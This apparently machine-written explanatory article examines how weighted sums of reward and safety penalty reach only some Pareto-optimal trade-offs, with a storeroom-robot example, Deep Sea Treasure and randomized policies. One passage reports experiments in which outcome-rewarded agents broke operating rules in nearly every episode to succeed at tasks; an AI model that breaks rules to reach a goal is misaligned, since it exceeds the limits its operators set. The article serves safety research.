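# Weighted sums of reward and safety penalty: which Pareto-optimal trade-offs they can reach, and what the alternatives reach

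## Why a penalty is added to a reward, and what counts as a Pareto-optimal trade-off

A weighted sum of reward and safety penalty is a single score for an automated system's behaviour, equal to the reward the system earns at its task minus a multiple of the harm it does along the way. The score is R − λH, where R is the reward, H is the measured harm, and λ (lambda) is the weight, the amount of reward that one unit of harm cancels. Combining reward and harm in this way is called linear scalarization. Designers use such scores mainly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and a training algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

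Designers add a penalty because the reward leaves something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard example. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, because the direct route is quicker and the reward has no term for vases. A designer who has thought of the vase can subtract points for breaking it. But the robot could damage many other things in the room, such as walls and electrical sockets, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them all and assign each a penalty.

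A reward is misspecified when it departs from what the designer wants in some situations the optimizer can reach. The box reward, for example, is fine in an empty room but misspecified in a furnished one. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about everything else in the environment. They expect most of the mistakes in the second part, because it has to cover whatever might happen outside the task. They use the term "side effect" only for damage that would still occur if training found the best behaviour for the stated reward. Better training cannot prevent such damage, so the score being optimized has to change.

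### The low-impact proposal and its relatives

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed an early general version of the penalty. They had in mind a very powerful AI with a simple goal, such as filtering the spam from one email account, a goal that shutting down the whole internet would also achieve. Instead of adding one prohibition after another, they gave the AI the objective

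U = u − μR

in which u scores the task, R is a penalty for having a large impact on the world and μ (mu) sets how much low impact matters relative to the task. The letters invite confusion. Their R is the penalty; from here on R always means reward, and their formula becomes R − λH, with their penalty in the place of H and their μ in the place of λ. (They also put an upper bound on u, so that no enormous gain at the task can pay for an enormous impact.)

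Armstrong and Levinstein measure the penalty against a baseline world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It compares the probability of each combination of values with the AI on and with the AI off, and takes the largest difference as the penalty. An AI that seized power would disturb many of those variables, whatever its goal. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that they want low negative impact, but they penalize all impact because nobody can define the negative kind in advance.

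Later proposals mostly keep this form. Lindner and colleagues write it as the specified reward minus λ times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state, and find that most of the literature fits. The proposals differ in how they measure deviation. "Relative reachability" counts the states the agent can no longer reach, so irreversible changes are penalized most, while "attainable utility preservation" measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and replaces the fixed λ with one that the method recalibrates as it runs.

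*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives an example that shows what the weight on the penalty does. An agent should avoid breaking a vase, but its task requires it to break some eggs. An impact measure registers both because both are irreversible. A moderate penalty outweighs the little time saved by walking through the vase but not the large reward for breaking the eggs, so nobody has to tell the agent which breakage was intended. This works only if the weight puts the penalty between the two gains.

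Language-model training uses the same form for a different purpose. A reward model, itself a trained network, scores the text, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that optimizing this score alone can lead to degenerate outputs and a loss of variety. Trainers therefore often subtract from this score a multiple of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. H is then a distance from a model that people already trust to write fluently, so it is only a proxy for harm.

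A recent experiment shows why people add penalties to rewards and why they do not use penalties alone. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents on tasks such as system administration, where an agent can get the right result by breaking the rules. On practice tasks that Li and Shi designed, agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to succeed but broke a rule in nearly every episode. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of real command-line tasks, a penalty on destructive commands cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a gap well within the variation between training runs. However, results from a model that fails about nine tasks in ten are weak evidence of how a penalty would affect a capable agent's success. Their method is also similar to R − λH rather than an exact instance of it, because it rescales the two signals separately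 before combining them and adds a credit for compliant actions. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept the penalty, task success fell to zero in every training run, since the easiest way to avoid breaking rules is to do nothing.

### Policies, returns and two separate numbers

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's action in each state. It is stochastic if it may choose at random and deterministic if it never does. A policy's return is the total reward over a run. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k for some γ below 1, and average the return over possible runs when chance is involved. R is this expected return, and H is the harm added up in the same way.

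Because both quantities are sums, a designer can subtract the penalty step by step. An agent that receives r − λh at each step receives R − λH over the whole run. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, show that this property lets a weighted sum turn a problem with several objectives into an ordinary one with a single reward, which standard algorithms can solve. This convenience explains much of the weighted sum's popularity.

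Adding a penalty to the reward is convenient, but its size is usually chosen by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a "semi-blind manual process". An engineer assigns points to events (for a reservoir, a large penalty for a flood and some reward for each unit of power), trains the agent, looks at what it does, and changes the points until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer stops at the first tolerable result without having seen the others, and one of those may be far better. By choosing the points, the engineer also decides how much flood risk to accept in exchange for power, a decision that belongs to the people who have to live with the floods.

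A single score also makes an agent's decisions hard to explain. Suppose a robot breaks a vase and someone asks why it did not swerve. An agent with one score can report only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate measures, in the example that Hayes and colleagues give, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point. A person can judge that explanation and dispute either the estimate or the priority. It is therefore useful to measure reward and harm separately before combining them.

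### Five plans for one robot

A robot carries boxes across a cluttered storeroom. Reward is the number of boxes it delivers in a run, and harm is the number of items it breaks. The designer wants high reward and low harm. The robot has five policies to choose from, here called plans, and for now it must pick one and carry it out.

| Plan | Harm (H) | Reward (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 1 | 4 |
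| Brisk | 4 | 6 |
| Clumsy | 5 | 5 |
| Hasty | 6 | 10 |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Brisk dominates Clumsy because it delivers six boxes rather than five and breaks four items rather than five. Someone who cares only about these two numbers, and prefers more boxes and fewer breakages, has no reason to choose Clumsy, however they weigh boxes against breakages.

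None of the other four plans dominates another. Ordered from least to most harm, they are Idle, Careful, Brisk and Hasty, with rewards of 0, 4, 6 and 10. In any pair, the plan with less harm also has less reward. Clumsy doesn't dominate any of them either, because only Hasty breaks more, and Hasty delivers twice as many boxes. An option is Pareto-optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no other available option dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such options, which here are Idle, Careful, Brisk and Hasty.

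"Optimal" is a weaker term here than it sounds. Idle does no work, yet it is on the frontier simply because no other plan breaks as little. Hasty is also on the frontier, although it breaks six items. Being on the frontier rules out harm that adds no reward, but it doesn't settle how to weigh reward against harm when the two conflict.

This distinction helps in interpreting results like those of Li and Shi. If their two groups of agents are equally successful, then the penalized agents dominate the others, and the penalty has prevented needless rule-breaking without reducing success. That is plausible because they chose the rules so that following or breaking them does not determine whether the task succeeds. By contrast, once Clumsy is ruled out, the storeroom robot can reduce breakages further only by handling fewer boxes.

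If we plot each plan with harm on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, better plans lie further up and to the left. Idle is at the bottom left corner, Careful is a little to the right and much higher, Brisk is further right and slightly higher still, and Hasty is at the top right. Clumsy is just below Brisk and to its right. A plan is dominated if another plan lies directly above it, directly to its left, or both above and to its left. Brisk therefore dominates Clumsy, and none of the other four plans is dominated.

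The convex hull of the five points is the smallest convex set that contains them. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A rubber band stretched around all five points and released would enclose the hull. The hull is also the set of all weighted averages of the points. For instance, the average of Idle and Hasty in equal parts has harm 3 and reward 5, halfway along the line between them.

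For the five plans, the band touches Idle, Careful, Hasty and Clumsy, and Brisk lies inside it. The hull and the frontier therefore differ, since Clumsy is a corner of the hull but is dominated, and Brisk is Pareto-optimal but lies in the interior. A Pareto-optimal plan's position relative to the hull determines whether any weight makes it a best choice. The plan is called supported if some weight does and unsupported if none does.

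Here "convex hull" has its geometric meaning, the whole area inside the band. The technical literature uses the term more narrowly. Roijers and colleagues use it only for the policies that are best for some choice of weights, and point out that this differs from the geometric meaning. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines it as the policies that no average of other policies dominates.

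### Four ways to choose, and what the plot leaves out

The plot alone doesn't determine which of the four remaining plans to use, and designers have four main ways to decide. They can fix a weight λ and have the robot maximize R − λH. They can set a harm limit ε (epsilon), the "budget" of impact that Amodei and colleagues mention as an alternative, and have the robot maximize reward among plans whose harm is at most ε. They can rank the objectives in a lexicographic order, so that the robot first minimizes harm and uses reward only to break ties, perhaps with some slack that allows slightly more harm than the minimum. Or they can compute many trade-offs first and let a person choose among the results.

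All four start from the measured numbers, and so does the frontier. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, distinguish the reward a designer writes down from a true reward that would fully capture the task in its setting. Nobody has the true reward, so it can't be plotted. The harm axis has a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent's impact can be neutral or even welcome, and a measure of size alone does not distinguish such impacts from harmful ones.

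Averages also leave out how much the harm varies between runs. A plan whose expected harm is 4 might break four items in every run, or break nothing in 90% of runs and forty items in the other 10%. Both cases appear as the same point on the plot. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where a patient cares more about the result of their own treatment than about the average over many patients.

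Measurement errors can change which plans are Pareto-optimal. Suppose two of the five items that Clumsy breaks are old crates the owner wanted broken up anyway, and the other plans break no such items. Clumsy's actual harm is then 3, not the measured 5. Brisk, with harm 4 and reward 6, no longer dominates Clumsy, with harm 3 and reward 5, and neither does any other plan. Clumsy is therefore Pareto-optimal, but a designer who relied on the measured harm would have discarded it.

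## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can select

The storeroom robot has four Pareto-optimal plans. A designer can select Idle, Careful or Hasty by choosing a suitable λ, but no value of λ selects Brisk.

| Plan | Score R − λH | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 4 − λ | 3.5 | 2 | −1 |
| Brisk | 6 − 4λ | 4 | −2 | −14 |
| Clumsy | 5 − 5λ | 2.5 | −5 | −20 |
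| Hasty | 10 − 6λ | 7 | −2 | −20 |

Careful scores more than Idle when λ is below 4, and more than Hasty when 4 − λ exceeds 10 − 6λ, which happens when λ is above 1.2. So Idle scores highest for λ above 4, Careful for λ between 1.2 and 4, and Hasty for λ below 1.2, with ties at 4 and 1.2.

For Brisk to match Careful, 6 − 4λ must be at least 4 − λ, so λ can be at most 2/3. For Brisk to match Hasty, 6 − 4λ must be at least 10 − 6λ, so λ must be at least 2. No λ meets both conditions. Brisk comes closest to matching both at λ = 1.2, where it scores 1.2 and the other two score 2.8.

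As a designer gradually lowers the weight, the robot therefore goes from breaking nothing to breaking one item, then six. An owner who can tolerate four breakages would want Brisk, which delivers the most boxes within that limit, but no weight will select it.

### Sliding a line across the plot

All plans with the same score c satisfy R − λH = c, or R = c + λH. With harm on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, this is a line with slope λ and intercept c, so a higher score gives a parallel line further up. Maximizing the weighted sum therefore means finding the highest line of slope λ that contains an achievable point. Every achievable point on that line has the maximum score.

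As the line slides up, it last touches Idle if its slope λ is 5, Careful if λ is 2, and Hasty if λ is 0.5. No weight selects Brisk, which has a harm of 4 and a reward of 6. The line through Careful and Hasty has slope 1.2 and a height of 7.6 at that harm, so Brisk lies 1.6 below it. A line through Brisk has Careful above it if the slope is more than 2/3 and Hasty above it if the slope is less than 2. Every slope meets at least one of these conditions, so the line can always slide further up. If Brisk delivered eight boxes instead of six, it would lie above the line from Careful to Hasty, and weights between 1 and 4/3 would select it.

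The same comparison works for any list of options. Each rival to a Pareto-optimal option sets a bound on the weight λ, equal to the difference in reward divided by the difference in harm. A more harmful rival sets a lower bound, because below it the rival's extra reward outweighs its extra harm. A less harmful rival sets an upper bound. The option is supported if some λ satisfies all these bounds. Careful's bounds allow any λ from 1.2 to 4, but Brisk's require λ to be at least 2 and at most 2/3, so no λ selects it.

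*Lesson 11*, Cordone's lecture slides on decision methods, defines an option's support as the set of weights that make it best. No weight makes Brisk best, so its support is empty. An option with some support is often best for a range of weights if the options form a finite list, as Careful is, but often at only one weight if the options vary continuously.

### A positive weight never selects a dominated option

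If λ is positive, every option that maximizes the weighted sum R − λH is Pareto-optimal, whatever the shape of the achievable set. Suppose option A has the highest score but option B dominates it. Then B has at least as much reward as A and at most as much harm, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. More reward raises the score, and so does less harm, because λ is positive. B therefore scores higher than A, which is a contradiction. For example, Brisk scores 1 + λ higher than Clumsy, so no positive weight selects Clumsy. Cordone gives the same proof for any number of objectives, provided each has a positive weight.

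The proof fails if either weight is zero. Suppose the robot had a sixth plan, Reckless, that delivers ten boxes and breaks eight items. Hasty dominates Reckless, but at λ = 0 both score 10, so an optimizer may return either. Any positive λ rules Reckless out. Minimizing harm alone puts zero weight on reward, which no finite λ can express. A plan that delivered two boxes without breaking anything would then tie with Idle, so the optimizer might return Idle. Options such as Reckless are weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no alternative is strictly better on every measure. If only one option has the best score, it is Pareto-optimal even with a zero weight, because any option that dominated it would have scored at least as well.

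### When every Pareto-optimal option has a weight

The converse needs an assumption about shape. Adding every point that an achievable point dominates (those directly below it, directly to its right, or both below and to the right) does not change the Pareto frontier. If the enlarged set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point maximizes aR − bH for some nonnegative weights a and b that are not both zero. When a is positive, dividing by a gives R − λH, with λ = b/a.

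To see why, consider a Pareto-optimal point P and the quadrant of points with strictly more reward and strictly less harm than P. No point of the enlarged set can lie in this quadrant, because some achievable point would then dominate P. The quadrant and the enlarged set are therefore disjoint convex sets, so the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a straight line with one set on each side. This line passes through P, since P belongs to the enlarged set and is the corner of the quadrant. The line cannot slope downwards, because the enlarged set contains everything directly to the right of P and everything directly below it, and a falling line through P would put these on opposite sides. So the line rises, or is horizontal or vertical, and no achievable point lies on the quadrant's side of it. It is the final position of a sliding line, and P is a best choice for the weight that its slope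 defines.

Horizontal and vertical lines correspond to zero weights, and some Pareto-optimal points can be reached only with a zero weight. In an exercise from Cordone, the task is to choose two non-negative numbers x and y, with x² + y at most 4, so that both 2x + y and x + 2y are large. The Pareto-optimal choices form a curve from (1/4, 63/16) to (1, 3). Strictly positive weights reach every point on the curve except its two ends, each of which maximizes the weighted sum only when one goal has zero weight.

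In *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, Geoffrion (1968) excluded such ends by defining a slightly narrower class of "properly efficient" options. At these options, the gain available in one objective cannot be arbitrarily large relative to the losses in the others. Geoffrion proved that when the objectives are concave functions on a convex set, the properly efficient options are exactly those that a weighted sum with strictly positive weights can select.

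Without convexity, the proof fails at the step that draws the separating line. The first step still holds, because no plan lies in Brisk's quadrant, where harm is below 4 and reward above 6. But a line separating the plans from the quadrant would have Careful and Hasty on the side away from it, along with every weighted average of the two. Three parts Careful to two parts Hasty gives a harm of 3 and a reward of 6.4, which is inside the quadrant, so no such line exists. A robot could achieve that average by picking between Careful and Hasty at random, but not if it must settle on one plan.

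If the enlarged set is convex, all the Pareto-optimal plans are supported, but they can all be supported even when it isn't. For a short list of plans, the enlarged set looks like a staircase, which is never convex if it has more than one step. Yet if Brisk delivered eight boxes, all the Pareto-optimal plans would still be supported. The requirement is that none of them lies inside the convex hull of the enlarged set.

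Unsupported options also occur in ordinary planning problems. Cordone gives the example of connecting three points with two of the three possible links, where each link has two kinds of cost. The three possible networks have total costs of (4, 23), (7, 21) and (9, 18), and none dominates another. With equal weights the sums are 27, 28 and 27, so the middle network is not selected, and any other weights favour one of its neighbours by a larger margin. Cordone points out that it may still be a good compromise. He adds that the share of supported solutions falls as the number of objectives grows, so a designer who penalizes several kinds of harm separately can reach a smaller share of the trade-offs with a weighted sum.

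One remedy is a non-linear utility, which Cordone notes can produce curves that reach unsupported options. If the storeroom penalty were 0.03 times the cube of the harm, Brisk would score highest, at 4.08, with Careful at 3.97 and Hasty at 3.52. However, only multipliers between about 0.026 and 0.032 select Brisk. The cube of a run's total harm also isn't the sum of the cubes at each step, so the designer loses the step-by-step subtraction that made the weighted sum convenient. More generally, standard value-learning updates assume that rewards add up over time, as Dornheim (2022) notes in *gTLO*, a paper on a non-linear training method.

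### A smooth trade-off where only the ends are reachable

The gaps can also occur when the options vary smoothly instead of forming a short list. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) analyse an example of this, adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. A designer chooses a setting x between 0 and π/2. The loss to minimize is cos x, so the reward is −cos x. The harm is sin x, which must not exceed a limit ε between 0 and 1. Increasing x lowers the loss but raises the harm, so the best permitted setting is x = arcsin ε, where the harm equals the limit.

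If we replace the limit with a weight λ, we minimize cos x + λ sin x. The second derivative of this sum is −cos x − λ sin x, which is negative everywhere between the two ends, so the minimum is at one of the ends. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, with the lowest loss and the maximum harm of 1. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, with no harm and the highest loss, and at exactly 1 the two ends tie. No weight selects a setting between the ends, even though every such setting is Pareto-optimal.

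This may surprise readers who handle limits with Lagrange multipliers. The correct multiplier for a limit is the weight that makes the changes in the loss and the weighted penalty cancel when x moves slightly from the best permitted setting. Here that condition is −sin x + λ cos x = 0, which gives λ = ε/√(1 − ε²).

Take ε = 0.6, which gives a multiplier of 0.75. The penalized sum is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25 at the desired setting, 1 at x = 0, and 0.75 at x = π/2. The derivative is zero at the desired setting because the sum is at its maximum there, which is the worst value in the range. An optimizer with exactly the right multiplier therefore returns x = π/2, where the harm is 1 instead of the permitted 0.6.

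The weight is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of harm. In this example, each further unit of harm adds more reward than the one before. If the weight is low enough for some harm to be worthwhile, more harm is even more worthwhile, so the optimizer chooses the maximum; otherwise it chooses none. An intermediate amount is best only when returns diminish, so that beyond some point another unit of harm adds less reward than the penalty subtracts.

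Ramirez and colleagues also prove that if the loss and the harm are both convex functions of the settings and the Lagrange multiplier exists, the constrained solution minimises the weighted sum that uses the multiplier as its weight. This sum is convex, so any point where its derivative is zero is a global minimum. Neural networks seldom meet the convexity condition. There is also no easy test for a gap, because checking the shape of the trade-off curve near a chosen limit requires solving the constrained problem there, which the weight was supposed to make unnecessary.

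In actual training, gradient descent moves downhill from wherever it starts, so it may not find the global minimum. With λ = 0.75 in the cosine example, a run that starts with x below about 0.64 ends at 0, and one that starts above it ends at π/2. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) describes this pattern in a different toy problem. The results fell into two clusters, and those in each cluster minimized only one of the two losses. Changing the weight altered how many starting points led to each cluster but produced no results in between.

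With a different model, the same losses and optimizer gave a range of trade-offs that changed smoothly with the weight. The shape of the frontier also depends on what the model can do, so a designer can't tell from the formulas for the reward and the penalty whether a weight will work.

### Deep Sea Treasure

In reinforcement learning, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that training should produce a set of policies that approximates the Pareto frontier, and that scalarization has fundamental limitations as a way to find such a set. They supported this with three test problems whose frontiers are known. Deep Sea Treasure, a common benchmark of this kind, also came from Vamplew's group, according to *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues,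 2021).

A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves one cell per step, which takes one unit of time. A run ends when it reaches one of ten treasures, which are worth more the further away they are. Here R is treasure value and H is time, although time isn't a safety harm. The Pareto-optimal policies are the shortest routes to the ten treasures. The table lists their lengths on the standard map with the original treasure values, which appear in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). On a plot of treasure value against steps, the last column is the height of the straight line between the nearest and furthest treasures at each number of steps.

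| Steps (H) | Treasure (R) | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 |

All eight intermediate treasures lie below the line, most of them far below it, so only the two extremes are supported. The line's slope is 123/18, or about 6.83. If the penalty per step is larger than that, the best policy takes the treasure next to the start, worth 1, and if it is smaller, the best policy goes to the treasure worth 124. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also counts two policies.

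Training results agree with the calculation. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with weights spread over the whole range and measured the results by hypervolume, the area of the plot between the policies found and a fixed reference point. With the reference point at 25 steps and no treasure, the weighted sum averaged 762. Training would produce the same value if it found only the two extreme policies, which cover 124 × 6 + 1 × 18 = 762. The full frontier covers 1,155. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, report more generally that scalarization functions often approximate the Pareto frontier poorly.

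The two extremes remain the only supported policies under discounting. At the discount factor of 0.9 that Van Moffaert and colleagues used, the treasure of 24 is worth about 6.8 and the nearer treasure of 16 about 6.9, so the nearer one now dominates.

*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists a "convex" version of the same map with different treasure values. The nearest treasure is worth 0.7, the next 8.2 and the furthest 23.7. The reward gained per extra step never rises from one treasure to the next, so all ten policies are supported in this version. The treasure worth 20.3 lies exactly on the line between its neighbours, worth 19.6 and 22.4, so it is optimal only at λ = 0.7, where it ties with both.

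*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) took its treasure values from an earlier paper. Its weighted sums found eight of the ten Pareto-optimal policies, and the researchers expected better-chosen weights to find the other two.

The original benchmark therefore proves that a weighted sum can miss most of a frontier, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the result depends on hand-picked treasure values. Cassimon and colleagues consider the problem too simple to represent practical ones. Their own version adds fuel as a third objective and lets the submarine accelerate. They found 9 of its 25 Pareto-optimal solutions (36%) inside the convex hull, compared with eight in ten in the original.

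Trying more weights does not find such solutions. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) describes methods that split a problem into many single-score problems, each with weights meant to target a particular region of the frontier. If these methods used a weighted sum on the original Deep Sea Treasure, a thousand different weights would still produce the same two policies.

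### What "convex" and "concave" mean for a frontier

The literature usually states that a weighted sum reaches all parts of the frontier only if the frontier is convex. Das and Dennis (1997) already called this well known when they published a geometrical argument for it in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. The statement is easy to misread because "convex" can describe either a curve or the region beside it, and which way a curve bends depends on the axes.

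Das and Dennis minimize all their objectives, as engineers often do. On a plot of two such objectives, a frontier that weighted sums can trace bulges towards the origin and is the graph of a convex function. On a plot of reward against harm, a frontier with the same property bulges up and to the left and is the graph of a concave function, the usual picture of diminishing returns.

Reinforcement-learning researchers generally maximize every objective and still call this favourable shape convex, because they are describing the region under the curve. Van Moffaert and colleagues apply the term to objects rather than curves, and they describe the Deep Sea Treasure frontier as entirely concave. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) also calls it concave. An economist who plotted treasure against steps would see mostly increasing returns and would probably call the curve convex.

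Checking whether the enlarged achievable set is convex avoids the confusion. On a smooth frontier, the set is convex exactly when each additional unit of harm adds no more reward than the one before.

Dornheim correctly writes that the policies a weighted sum can find lie in convex regions of the frontier. But even with the right meaning of "convex", some policies in such regions are unreachable. On the original Deep Sea Treasure map, going from the treasure of 8 to the treasure of 16 takes one more step, while gaining the next 8 units takes four. The treasure of 16 therefore lies well above the line between its two neighbours, in a locally convex region. Yet no λ makes it a best choice, because λ would have to be at most 8 to match the treasure of 8 and at least 10.8 to match the treasure of 124.

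## Checking whether randomized behaviour removes the gap

No weight selects Brisk, but that matters only if the robot must use the same plan on every run. Suppose it can instead choose at random before each run, taking Hasty with probability 0.6 and Careful with probability 0.4. Its expected harm is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4, and its expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Brisk has the same harm but a reward of only 6, so the mixture dominates it. An owner who cares only about expected reward and harm therefore has no reason to want Brisk.

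The same reply works for Deep Sea Treasure. If a submarine chooses at random between the nearest and the furthest treasure, its average result lies on the straight line between those two outcomes. When it averages 9 steps, it collects an average of 55.7, while the direct 9-step route collects 16.

If only expected totals count, allowing policies to randomize removes the gap in any Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The set of achievable expected totals is then convex, so every Pareto-optimal point maximizes some weighted sum.

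### Why randomizing makes the achievable set convex

The proof works with how often the agent takes each action in each state. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a, with later visits discounted by γ just as later rewards are. If the action earns reward r(s, a) and does harm h(s, a), then

R = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a) and H = Σ μ(s, a) h(s, a),

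where both sums run over all states and actions. R and H are therefore linear in μ.

An occupancy measure cannot be negative, and it has to balance. The visits to a state s′ must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) P(s, a, s′).

Here p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. These conditions are linear, so if two occupancy measures satisfy them, their average μ does too. The policy that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a), divided by the total of μ over all actions in s, produces this average. That policy's reward and harm are the averages of the original two rewards and harms, so the achievable set is convex.

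When there are finitely many states and actions, the conditions define a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. On a plot of reward against harm, it becomes a polygon. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that this polygon is the convex hull of the points that deterministic policies achieve. It also shows that stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, reach every achievable point, so an agent gains nothing in expected totals by remembering the past.

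Averaging two policies' occupancy measures is different from averaging their action probabilities. Suppose two policies differ in a single state, where the first spends 20% of its time and the second 60%. A formula in Luo and Pappas (2026), *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, shows that to get long-run results halfway between the two, the agent should take the first policy's action on a quarter of its visits to that state. Taking it on half the visits would give results closer to the first policy's.

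Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning were slow to adopt this result. Lu, Herman and Yu report in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that for more than a decade the field believed that the achievable set of stationary policies was not convex and that the weighted sum therefore missed parts of the frontier. They proved that the set is convex, and they acknowledge that this also follows from older work on constrained decision processes.

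One of their examples, with two states and two actions, shows the gap and how randomizing removes it. Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to be in either state next, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies score (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2) on two objectives, where higher is better on both. None of the four dominates another, but, as with Brisk, no weighted sum selects the one that scores (10, 2.5). An agent that randomizes in the first state, choosing its two actions with probabilities 5/12 and 7/12, scores (10, 4.5), which dominates (10, 2.5).

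That agent needs to randomize in only one state, and this is typical. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that neighbouring corners of the frontier almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state, and uses this to trace the whole frontier from one corner to the next. Luo and Pappas prove the same structure for long-run averages and bound the number of policies in a mixture. With K objectives, the flat faces that make up the frontier have at most K − 1 dimensions. Any point on such a face is a weighted average of at most K of its corners, so a mixture of K deterministic policies is enough to reach it. For reward and one kind of harm, a mixture needs at most two policies, and adding a second kind of harm raises the maximum to three.

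### The tie at λ = 1.2

The mixture of Hasty and Careful is on the frontier, so it is a best choice at some weight, which here is λ = 1.2. At that weight the mixture scores 7.6 − 1.2 × 4 = 2.8, the same as Careful, Hasty and every other mixture of the two. An optimizer may return any of them, with an expected harm anywhere from 1 to 6. It returns Hasty at λ = 1.19 and Careful at λ = 1.21.

Every convex polygon has this problem. In the two-state example, the only weights that allow randomized policies are equal weights and weights in the ratio 1 to 5. All others select one of three deterministic policies. Lu and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms miss most of the frontier because they favour deterministic policies and because nobody can set a weight precisely enough to produce a tie. The theorem guarantees that a suitable weight exists, but even with that exact weight, training would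 return an arbitrary policy from the tied set, so the designer could not use it to obtain a particular trade-off.

A designer who has found both Careful and Hasty can set the probability of using each plan directly, without choosing a weight. For an expected harm of 4, the probability of Hasty must be (4 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.6. Setting this probability amounts to choosing a harm limit. The designer has to calculate it deliberately, because an algorithm that adjusts λ during training to meet the limit may keep switching between the two plans.

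Lu and colleagues propose removing ties by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus equals a constant α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, and entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. The frontier then becomes curved, and each weight selects a single point on it. Suppose the storeroom robot receives this bonus for its choice among the five plans, with α = 1. At λ = 1.12 it picks Hasty 53% of the time, Careful 35%, Brisk 9%, and Idle or Clumsy the remaining 3%. Its expected harm is about 3.9, whereas without the bonus it would always pick Hasty at that weight, with a harm of 6. But the robot now sometimes uses plans that it should never use, and its expected reward is 7.3, while the best mixture with the same harm would earn 7.5. A smaller bonus loses less reward but makes the result more sensitive to the weight.

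In tests on four simulated robots, the method earned higher returns than earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between training runs. On the one robot tested with different bonus sizes, too large a bonus lowered final performance. The tests measured average weighted return over random weights, so they do not show how closely a designer can hit a chosen trade-off.

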